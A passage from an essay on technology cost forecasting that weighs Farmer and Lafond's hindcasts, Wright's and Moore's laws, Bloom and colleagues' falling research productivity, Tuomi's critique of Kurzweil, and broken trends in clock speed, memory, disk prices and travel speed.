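| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 35 | factor of 114 | 4.2 |
| Milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 18% | 7% | 9% | 3.4 |

The most certain forecast of the three is for milk, which is not an information technology and barely improves, though its series measures performance instead of cost. The forecast for DNA sequencing is almost useless for planning because, with 13 years of data, the band runs from a 130-fold fall in cost to a 155,000-fold one, even without linked shocks. The hindcast could not check such a forecast either, because it needed six years of data for the estimate, which left only seven to forecast.

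Farmer and Lafond found that volatility generally rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate. By this formula, a technology with a drift of −0.10 has a volatility of about 0.10, and one with a drift of −0.50 has a volatility of 0.40. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 1.45 for the first and 4.7 for the second. They suggest this may be because investors trade risk against return, or because faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

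Kurzweil forecasts dates, and the error in a date is the error in cost divided by the drift, shown in the last column of the table. An error of a factor of 2.4 in transistor costs is less than two years of progress, while an error of 7 per cent in the cost of milk is more than three. So a forecaster can date a milestone in transistor costs more closely than one in milk, even though the cost itself is harder to predict. This is possible only because transistor costs are unusually steady for something that improves so fast, with a volatility of 0.24 where the line gives 0.40. DNA sequencing has the largest errors of the three in both cost and date.

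Information technologies do stand out for speed. The five fastest of the 53 were DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes, with drifts between −0.84 and −0.36. The next was polyester fibre at −0.12. Black-and-white televisions also handle information, but their drift was only −0.07, the same as for the plastic PVC. This may be partly because televisions improved greatly in quality, which the price per set doesn't measure.

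### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

Farmer and Lafond introduce their method with three sources of electricity whose costs changed very differently. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Nuclear power generally got two or three times more expensive. Solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, a 2,330-fold drop after adjusting for inflation.

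Nuclear power and solar panels were both new in the 1950s, so age doesn't explain the difference. Coal is easier to explain. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) broke down the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. They point out that coal is a traded commodity. If everyone could see that its price was going to fall, traders could profit from that, and their trading would remove the trend. Panels and power stations aren't traded this way, and the cost of building coal plants did fall for decades.

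Even if coal plants became very cheap to build, the price of their electricity would still have to cover the cost of the coal. Early plants turned less than 3 per cent of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the American average was about a third, and it has stayed there. A forecaster who splits a product into parts should therefore check whether any large part is a commodity, because a commodity's price has no trend to extend.

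Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5 per cent that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, using a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes up to 2013. We can check this by comparing the forecast fall over the 17 years, 1.7, with the typical error, which is 1.03 with linked shocks. If the cost did not fall, the forecast would be off by 1.65 typical errors, which happens about one time in twenty. Without linked shocks, the probability would have been about 1 per cent.

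Their central forecast for 2026 works out at 22 cents per watt in 2013 money, with two-thirds of outcomes between 9 and 53 cents. pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives 10.9 cents for a mainstream Chinese panel in late July 2026, before shipping. After roughly 40 per cent inflation since 2013, that is about 8 cents in 2013 money, a little below the forecast range. American buyers paid about 34 cents in early 2026, roughly three times the Chinese and European prices, according to S&P Global (2026). The American price is about 24 cents in 2013 money, close to the central forecast.

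The 5 per cent outcome now looks very unlikely, because the price of Chinese panels would have to rise tenfold by 2030, and that of American panels more than threefold. The comparison isn't exact, since Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices and the Chinese figure is an export price for one type of panel.

It is also a price, not a cost. pv magazine's *Global solar module prices largely stabilize with upward momentum* (2025) reports a then-record low of 8.4 cents in February 2025. Early in 2026 prices jumped by more than 30 per cent, although the technology had not changed. pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) attributes much of the jump to China's decision to end a 9 per cent tax rebate on exports, which led buyers to rush their orders before the deadline. The volatility term is meant to account for shocks like this, which are a reason not to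 read much into any single year.

The forecasts did less well for electricity from the panels. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that power from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected range for 2030 of 0.4 to 11 cents. Power from large solar plants costs about two-thirds as much, which implies a little over 2 cents in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives the actual world average for new large plants that year as 4.4 cents, or about 3 cents after inflation. The actual cost was well inside the range but above the central forecast, although the panels themselves were cheaper than expected.

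The two results are consistent because a solar plant needs frames, wiring, labour, land and a loan as well as panels. Farmer and Lafond warned that these other costs were falling more slowly than the cost of panels. Dardour and colleagues find that solar costs have begun to level off and expect them to fall less steeply up to 2035. They add that the cost of capital is now the main constraint in many markets. The levelised cost of solar electricity rose slightly in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* (2026).

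Experts have not obviously done better than trend lines. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test in which experts and simple models forecast the costs of six energy technologies. All the methods tended to err in the other direction, predicting that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

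### Forecasting from production

Moore's law links progress to the passage of time, while Wright's law links it to production. Oddly, the two forecast about equally well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using nearly the same data. They had to exclude DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and used 51 technologies.

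Wright's law had a large advantage in these tests because its forecasts used each industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. When one rule's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount.

The reason is that cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If the running total grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. For solar panels, cost fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, and the total doubled about every 2.2 years. That works out to a fall of 11 per cent a year, which matches the trend over time.

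Yearly production fluctuates much more than cumulative production, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for this smoothing. If production grows by about 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of the cumulative total varies only about a fifth as much as that of yearly output. Telling the two laws apart would require industries whose output surged or collapsed, and the data include few of them.

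Their estimates bear on why information technologies improve so quickly. The yearly falls here come from the drifts:

| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Time for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 years | 39% |
| Memory chips | 38% | 1.1 years | 36% |
| Formaldehyde | 42% | 8.2 years | 7% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.2 years | 11% |
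| Danish wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 years | 4% |

With each doubling of cumulative production, memory chips fell in price by no greater a percentage than formaldehyde did. Chips got cheaper five times faster per year because the industry doubled its cumulative output every 13 months, while formaldehyde makers took eight years. If Wright's law is causal, chips are special mainly because demand for them kept growing so quickly.

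There are two reasons to be cautious about that. Most of the series don't go back to the start of the industry, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production, and their method makes slow-growing products appear to improve more with each doubling of production. The more serious problem is that lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more chips when they get cheaper, whatever the reason for the fall in cost. Funk and Magee's technologies, which improved quickly before anyone sold them, are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Wright's law.

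The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law hardly matters for an ordinary forecast, and Moore's law is simpler because the forecaster doesn't also have to predict output. The choice matters a lot to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Under Wright's law, a subsidy that makes output double sooner also makes costs fall sooner. Under Moore's law, costs fall with time regardless of output, so the government could save its money and wait.

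### What the hindcasts leave out

All three studies relied on whatever data were available, and people seldom compile decades of cost figures for a product that failed. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published work on learning curves, which they say probably biases the sample strongly. They suspect a similar bias in the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles.

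Farmer and Lafond's selection adds a subtler bias. They dropped the 13 technologies whose complete series showed no significant trend, which a forecaster partway through a series couldn't have known. Someone who had seen a few good years for nuclear power or sugar might well have extended the trend, and those failures are missing from the 6,391 forecasts. The published margins therefore apply to technologies that improved over the period as a whole, and are probably too narrow for a technology whose future is unknown.

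The 6,391 forecasts are also less varied than they might appear, because a long series allows far more starting years than a short one. The milk series, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the forecasts by Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, or about a fifth. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing together supply about a sixth. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall pattern stays much the same when every technology gets equal weight, or when a random half of the technologies is left out. But neither check accounts for kinds of technology that were never in the data.

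Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. These series stop just before the 1973 oil embargo, which raised the price of oil, the raw material for much of the chemical industry. A hindcast through the following decade would probably have shown larger errors.

The data include some breaks in trend, so the average errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond reasonably conclude that breaks are not so large or so common that they make forecasting hopeless, but this conclusion is about averages. The method widens the margin a little for every technology and cannot identify the one whose trend is about to end. The cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 until 1970. A forecaster in 1970 had almost seventy years of data, so the formula would have put little weight on the chance that its estimate of the drift was wrong. Costs then rose for the next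 twenty years, partly because of pollution controls.

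## Research effort behind the exponentials

A cost series shows what an industry achieved, but not how much research it took. A trend that depends on growing research budgets is fragile, because no industry's research spending can outgrow the economy forever.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research behind chips, crops and medicine. They found that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

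### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Self-improvement with φ = 1 would keep this ratio constant.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a wage. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a degree to get the number of graduates the money could have hired. This adjusts for rising wages, which make a team of the same size cost more each year. It also allows for a decline in researchers' talent, since weaker researchers presumably earn less and so count for less. The measure also converts spending on laboratory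 equipment and computers into researchers.

They measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed doubled every two years throughout. (They give this as 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, or 41 per cent from one year to the next.) Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the extra researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about 40 days.

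The size of the fall depends on whose spending is included. The last column of the table uses the effort equation, with λ = 1, to estimate how much chips would have improved if effort had stayed at its 1971 level. The actual gain, at a doubling every two years, was about 3 million-fold.

| Spending counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Gain in transistors per chip with effort frozen in 1971 |
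|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 1,100-fold |
| Each firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 3,200-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold | 2,000-fold |
| All spending by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 26-fold | 750-fold |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 130-fold |

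The Intel figure is the least informative because it mostly reflects the company's growth from a small, young firm, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, into a large one. The other four estimates differ by a factor of about three, but all show a large fall.

### Better computers, less progress per researcher

Chip designers had better computers every year from 1971 to 2014, and software took over more of the circuit layout, but progress per researcher still fell. Using better computers to design better chips was therefore not enough to keep Moore's law going, and the industry made up the difference by spending more.

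Better tools may still have helped. An 18-fold rise in effort over 21.5 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. In the effort equation this gives a β of about 0.19, and so a φ of about 0.81. Chips got harder to improve, but only slowly. This could be partly because tools helped or because the problems were not getting much harder, and Bloom and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations.

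With effort frozen in 1971, the formula gives an 1,100-fold gain by 2014, which is about 10 doublings instead of 21.5. By then the doubling time would have stretched to nearly eight years. So rising research effort accounts for roughly half of the doublings in the main estimate. (This assumes that one value of β held for the whole period, which nobody has shown.)

Kurzweil's theory can explain the rising budgets, since money is its second feedback loop. But in his 2001 model the growth rate rises with the budgets, while the actual rate stayed the same.

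He has a better reply in his theory of successive methods. All the research that Bloom and colleagues counted for chips went into the integrated circuit, the fifth of his five methods of computing. He expects each method to run into diminishing returns before the next one takes over, so he would predict a falling return on chip research. Testing the whole theory would require counting the research behind relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors as well, and checking whether research productivity recovered each time a new method took over.

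### Crops and medicine

Crop yields are a useful comparison because crops are not an information technology. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with public and private research spending. They first counted only research on better seeds, then added research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

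| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in seed research | Change in research productivity | Rise with crop protection included | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | down 52-fold | 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | down 19-fold | 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | up by two-thirds |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

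The definition of effort can change the result. For cotton, including crop protection turns a clear fall into a rise. The other three crops show a fall under either definition.

By the narrower count, research productivity fell by about 6 per cent a year for crops, close to the 6.8 per cent for chips. But a 23-fold rise in corn research accompanied roughly one doubling of yields, while an 18-fold rise in chip research accompanied more than 21 doublings. Research effort therefore grew far less per doubling for chips than for corn. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that something about chips is unusual, though the cause could as easily be miniaturisation or modularity as feedback.

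Medicine needs a different measure of output, because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues therefore asked how many researchers it took to produce a constant number of new drugs or years of life saved, rather than constant percentage growth in either.

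Even by this easier standard, research productivity fell. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States shows little trend, while drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the fall over the whole period was 5-fold.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on diseases by the number of scientific publications. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8, but the years saved per cancer publication of any kind fell by a factor of only 1.2. Publication counts also rise when scientists split their results into more papers, so I trust the medical figures less than those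 for chips.

### Is a constant percentage the right standard?

One objection is to the choice of measure, not the data. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier draft that put the rise in researchers at 25-fold, points out that chips became some 32 million times denser over the same period. On this view, it isn't surprising that doubling such a large number takes more people than doubling a small one. In absolute terms, each researcher in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971.

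Both descriptions are correct, as Bloom and colleagues partly concede when they write that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of measure is debatable when judging scientists, but the percentage growth rate is the right one for extending a straight line on a log plot, because the line continues only if that rate does.

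Transistors per chip is also an imperfect measure of progress. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how Intel's Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998, because Intel moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor chip. Memory packs transistors much more tightly than processing circuits do, so the count more than doubled without a matching advance in the processor itself. Speed or cost might be a better measure, but using either would show constant research productivity only if its growth rate had risen about as much as research effort, which has grown 18-fold since 1971. No published series for computing shows a rise close to that.

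Errors in counting research effort could distort the result more. If the early figures miss some firms, the measured rise in effort is too large. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by including companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Help from other fields, such as materials science, would make chip research look more productive than it was, so it can't explain the fall in research productivity unless that help was shrinking.

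The main estimate has held up reasonably well. The 2020 journal version kept the 18-fold figure from 2017. Nintil reports that Böeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found the same pattern. In the United States, research productivity also fell in more than 85 per cent of the listed companies in Bloom and colleagues' sample, by an average of about 10 per cent a year. Company accounts are rougher data than the case studies, but they make it less likely that chips and crops were unrepresentative.

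### Moore's law as a schedule

Chip makers had to decide every year to spend more on research. They kept doing so partly because they knew what their rivals, suppliers and customers expected of the next generation of chips, and when they expected it.

In 1965, Moore forecast how many components a chip should have for the lowest cost per component. He reasoned that adding components spreads a chip's cost over more of them, until defects ruin too many chips. The best number was rising as manufacturing improved, and he expected it to double every year until 1975. That year he changed the doubling time to two years. He later recalled that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the new forecast.

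The schedule became stricter around 1980 in the market for memory chips. One company's chip could replace another's, so buyers chose mainly on price. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived every two or three years, and costs fell quickly as production grew. A company that was late with a new generation had to sell at prices its rivals had already driven down, before its own costs had fallen.

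Being too ambitious was just as dangerous. For the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips, most American firms tried techniques they would need for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms mostly refined their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had about three-quarters of world sales. Before foreign competition, the American delays would probably have postponed the whole generation. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre of memory chip doubled about every 26 months.

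The industry later wrote the schedule down in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, where an international group of experts set out what they expected each generation to require. The 2001 edition covered the years up to 2016. A shared schedule helps because a new generation needs many companies to be ready at once. Equipment makers have to start on a machine years before any chip maker can use it, and computer makers design products around chips that don't exist yet. If they all plan for the same date, each can invest with less fear of being early.

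A schedule still can't deliver a product that is technically impossible. Carmakers could agree to double fuel economy every two years, but no known technology would take a car 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. Chip makers had a feasible next step because they could shrink the components. The schedule also doesn't explain the growth in supercomputer speed, which depends on memory, cooling, wiring and software as well as chips.

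Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove the industry. He notes that the 2001 roadmap defined the law as a doubling every 18 months but forecast that processors would take three years to double. He argues that new markets gave chip makers new demand whenever they had trouble selling what they could make, first from calculators, then from larger computers, the personal computer and the web. This also fits the effort equation, since sales pay for research. But it is compatible with a schedule, because the new markets supplied the money and the schedule influenced when companies spent it. The struggle over 64-kilobit memory is hard to explain unless companies shared some expectation of what was due.

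The rivalry between Gillette and Schick resembles this only in part. It probably brought some launches forward, but no supplier or customer had to build a product around the six-bladed razor, so nobody else depended on it arriving on time. Memory buyers also wanted more bits for their money, so chip makers competed to supply them. Shavers wanted a good shave, and Gillette could stop adding blades without losing its business to a firm that kept adding them.

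### Tuomi and Kurzweil on the word "exponential"

Tuomi argued in 2002 that chips had never followed Moore's law, a stronger claim than doubting its cause. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that he and Kurzweil would debate the law of accelerating returns at a conference that year.

Tuomi argues in part that Moore's law kept changing. Popular accounts give a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore disowned: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." Other accounts apply the law to processing speed or to the price of computing. Small differences in the doubling time compound. Over forty years, doubling every year gives about 100 million times as much growth as doubling every three years.

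Tuomi also checked the numbers. The halving times below follow from the yearly price falls that he cites from Berndt and colleagues:

| Intel processors | Time for transistors to double | Desktop computers | Yearly fall in price, adjusted for quality | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decade of microprocessors | 22 months | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| From the 80386 family | 33 months | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
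| Pentium to Pentium II | 54 months | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |

Tuomi calculates halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concludes that the price of computing never halved every 18 months. But he has converted the percentages wrongly. Twenty-four months is how long a quantity growing by 41 per cent a year takes to double, whereas a price falling by 41 per cent a year halves in under 16 months. On these figures, the 18-month rule was wrong for the 1980s and slightly too slow for the late 1990s. The figures are uncertain, though. Tuomi also cites Pakes's estimate that prices fell by only 17 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, which means halving in about 45 months.

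In the table, growth in transistors slowed down, while the fall in prices sped up, as Kurzweil's double exponential requires. Tuomi treats both as evidence against exponential growth because he calls growth exponential only if its rate is fixed once and the future then depends only on the present state, like money in an account at fixed interest. Any lasting change in the rate, up or down, means the growth is not exponential. He thinks such growth is rare in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter."

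Kurzweil calls any growth that keeps multiplying "exponential", even if its rate changes. Tuomi used the word differently, so Kurzweil's comparison with his 1967 computer did not answer Tuomi, though each was right by his own definition.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of 24.5 months. Someone who extended a two-year doubling from 1971 would have been only about 25 per cent too high after 29 years, even though growth slowed partway through. A rate can therefore vary considerably and still be useful for long forecasts if it returns to its average, but nobody could have known during the slowdown that it would.

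Tuomi predicted that the industry's self-sustaining growth would end soon, because computing was becoming a large enough part of the economy for ordinary limits on demand to apply. Kurzweil's figures for computing per dollar up to 2024 show that the growth lasted longer than Tuomi expected.

### Whether computing speeds up the whole economy

Exponential progress in computing need not make the economy grow faster. Bloom and colleagues estimate that effective research in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Productivity growth did not speed up, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Inventors opened up new fields during this period, including computing, but these did not make up for diminishing returns in the old ones.

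The economist William Nordhaus tested the stronger claim, that information technology is carrying the economy towards a singularity, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His answer turns on how easily computing can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the standard model

spending on computing ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of computing)^(1−σ)

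Suppose computing becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value. Computing becomes a trivial expense, and the economy can grow only about as fast as the things computers can't replace. If σ is 1.5, the ratio rises tenfold. Computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which grows faster and faster.

Nordhaus looked for signs of the second case, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a shift within capital towards computers and software. Five of his seven tests failed. The other two passed, but the quantities they measured were changing so slowly that, at the same pace, a singularity was still about a century away.

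These tests are more informative than another chart of computing power because they measure effects outside the computer industry. But they reflect how well computers could replace people and machines in the decades before large language models. If AI can do work that earlier software could not, σ rises, and past trends in these shares become poor predictors of future ones.

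## Trends that broke, inside and outside information technology

Kurzweil's 2005 book charts processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second. On its log plot, the speed climbs in a fairly straight line until 2016. Actual clock speeds stopped rising much in about 2004, before the book came out. Processors are clearly an information technology, so an exponential trend can break even in information technology.

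A handful of broken trends is a poor basis for estimating how often trends break, because anyone who collects them leaves out the ones that continued. Hindcasts are better for estimating that. But the histories of broken trends do help us understand why trends break and whether a forecaster could have predicted it.

### Processor clock speed

According to its source note, Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed* takes its figures for 1976 to 1999 from a study of personal computers and those from 2001 onwards from a 2002 update of the chip industry's roadmap. Clock speed rose from 1.35 megahertz (million steps a second) in 1976 to 414 megahertz in 1999, an average of 28 per cent a year. In the 1990s it rose by about 40 per cent a year.

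The roadmap forecast slower growth than the trend, with clock speed rising by about 19 per cent a year from 4 gigahertz (billion steps a second) in 2004 to 19.3 gigahertz in 2013. The fastest desktop processors of 2013 ran at between 4 and 5 gigahertz, so the forecast was about four times too high.

The forecast had a physical basis in Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

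C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise it by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length on a chip by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so f can rise by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor halves, and since twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. Buyers get a chip that is 40 per cent faster and no hotter. Components were shrinking by a factor of about 1.19 a year, by Kurzweil's figures, which matches the roadmap's 19 per cent.

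Dennard scaling works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and if engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off. The leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. By about 2004, leakage was using a large part of a chip's power, and chipmakers had to stop lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

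With V fixed, the fall in C and the rise in f cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor. Doubling the number of transistors in each square millimetre then doubles the heat it gives off. Makers couldn't remove that much heat at a price that buyers of desktop computers would pay, so they stopped raising f.

A forecaster could have found a warning in the power that chips used, which had also grown exponentially for years before it levelled off, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Under ideal Dennard scaling, a chip of a given size would have used the same power in every generation. But in the 1990s designers raised clock speed about twice as fast as shrinking the transistors alone allowed, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps, and the extra speed produced extra heat. Nobody would have expected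 a desktop chip's power use to keep growing exponentially for another decade.

Laboratory evidence was misleading. The Kurzweil Library's *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (2002), a summary of a New York Times article, describes part of an Intel processor that ran at 10 gigahertz at room temperature. This seemed to meet Kurzweil's condition that further methods must exist to continue growth. But one small circuit is much easier to cool than a whole chip. A prototype is good evidence only if it tests the likely limit, which in this case was cooling.

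### Memory and disk prices

The price of DRAM, the main memory in computers, has kept falling, but more slowly. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that it fell by about 36 per cent a year between 1957 and 2018, which halves the price every year and a half. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 15 per cent a year, or 12 per cent in a second dataset. Someone who extended the long-run rate from 2010 would have expected memory to be 36 times cheaper by 2018, but it was less than four times cheaper. That forecast would have been wrong by nearly a factor of ten after eight years, whereas the typical error for transistors over ten years in Farmer and Lafond's model is a factor of 3.2.

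Growth in the capacity of memory chips had started to slow earlier. Rieber quotes a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, according to which capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, or 59 per cent a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years (41 per cent a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19 per cent a year). The cause was at least partly physical. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough for the chip to detect, however small the cell becomes. Makers have therefore had to build taller and narrower capacitors, which gets harder with each generation.

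Memory prices rose steeply in 2026 because of demand from AI data centres, whose owners ordered early to secure their supply. TrendForce, a research firm, forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 90 per cent in the first quarter, the steepest quarterly rise on record, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’*. At the slower rate of decline since 2010, prices would take four years to reverse a rise of that size.

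The trend in hard disk prices broke more suddenly. Hard disks were the second-fastest improving of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and Rieber describes their price per gigabyte as falling exponentially for about thirty years. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and prices rose. Some computing companies had set their prices assuming that disks would keep getting cheaper, and they struggled to provide their services at those prices.

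The floods explain the jump in 2011, but they don't explain well why prices stayed fairly flat for years after the factories had reopened. Disk makers were also running into a physical problem, because magnetic grains that are too small lose their direction through ordinary heat. Mergers had left only three large manufacturers. A forecaster who attributed the whole break to the floods would have expected prices to resume falling at the old rate.

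Disk prices then rose again. A gigabyte on a consumer drive cost about 2 cents in late 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, the price of a 30-terabyte data-centre drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, or from 1.7 to 4.1 cents a gigabyte. Those figures come from a company that sells storage systems, but other reports also show prices rising. Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices* reports that average disk prices rose 46 per cent between September and January. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reports that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row by June, because makers served data centres first and ran short of ordinary drives. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that hard disk and solid-state drive prices had both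 doubled.

The error in forecasting demand seems to have been quite small. An executive at the disk maker Seagate said his team had expected demand for storage to grow by less than 20 per cent a year, but it was growing by around 25 per cent. Over five years, that difference compounds to a little over a fifth more storage than planned. When factories are full and new ones take years to build, a shortage of that size can more than double the price.

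Meanwhile, the technology kept improving. In March 2026 Seagate began shipping drives of up to 44 terabytes that heat each spot on the disk as they write to it, which gets around the problem with small grains. The amount of data a disk can hold therefore rose in the same year as the price of storing it. Seagate and its rival Western Digital have sold their output of data-centre drives through 2027, so prices are unlikely to return quickly to their old levels.

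### Top travel speed

People were extending trends in travel speed long before anyone charted computing. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, traced top speed from walking and horses to trains, aircraft and rockets in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). In his account, the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off and a faster kind took over, as Kurzweil would later say of computing. The combined curve bent upwards even on a log plot.

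Stine says that officers in the US Air Force's research office drew this curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and one of its probes reached escape velocity in January 1959.

The story should be read with some caution, because it rests on Stine's word and he published it more than three years after Sputnik. He worked closely with a former head of the research office, so he was well placed to know what happened, but he may have heard a flattering version. Stine says the officers drew the curve to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act.

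Extrapolating the aircraft speeds Stine lists doesn't give 1957 either. He has aircraft reaching Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952, so their speed doubled in five years. Orbital speed is about 13 times Mach 2, so if speeds had kept doubling every five years, aircraft would have reached it in about 1970. To get 1957, the officers must have included rockets or bent the curve sharply upwards.

Still, a steep curve was a better guide than expert opinion at the time. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of a planetarium in Philadelphia predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

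Stine extended the same curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", though he admitted he had no idea how. His other curves also went to infinity before 2000, and from them he predicted that people born after that year would live forever and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun gives out. Sullivan (1996) recommends the article in *PREDICTION* to anyone who likes to attach dates to forecasts. Stine's article has the same flaw as the razor hyperbola, though it uses much more data.

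The top speed at which people travel stopped rising in 1969. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour returning from the Moon, and no crew since has gone noticeably faster. Between the first supersonic flight in 1947 and Apollo 10, top speed had doubled about every four years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, astronauts would pass the speed of light in the early 2030s.

Physics forbids that, but the trend ended at less than a 25,000th of the speed of light, so something else stopped it. One obstacle was fuel. For a rocket

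mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel = e^(Δv/u)

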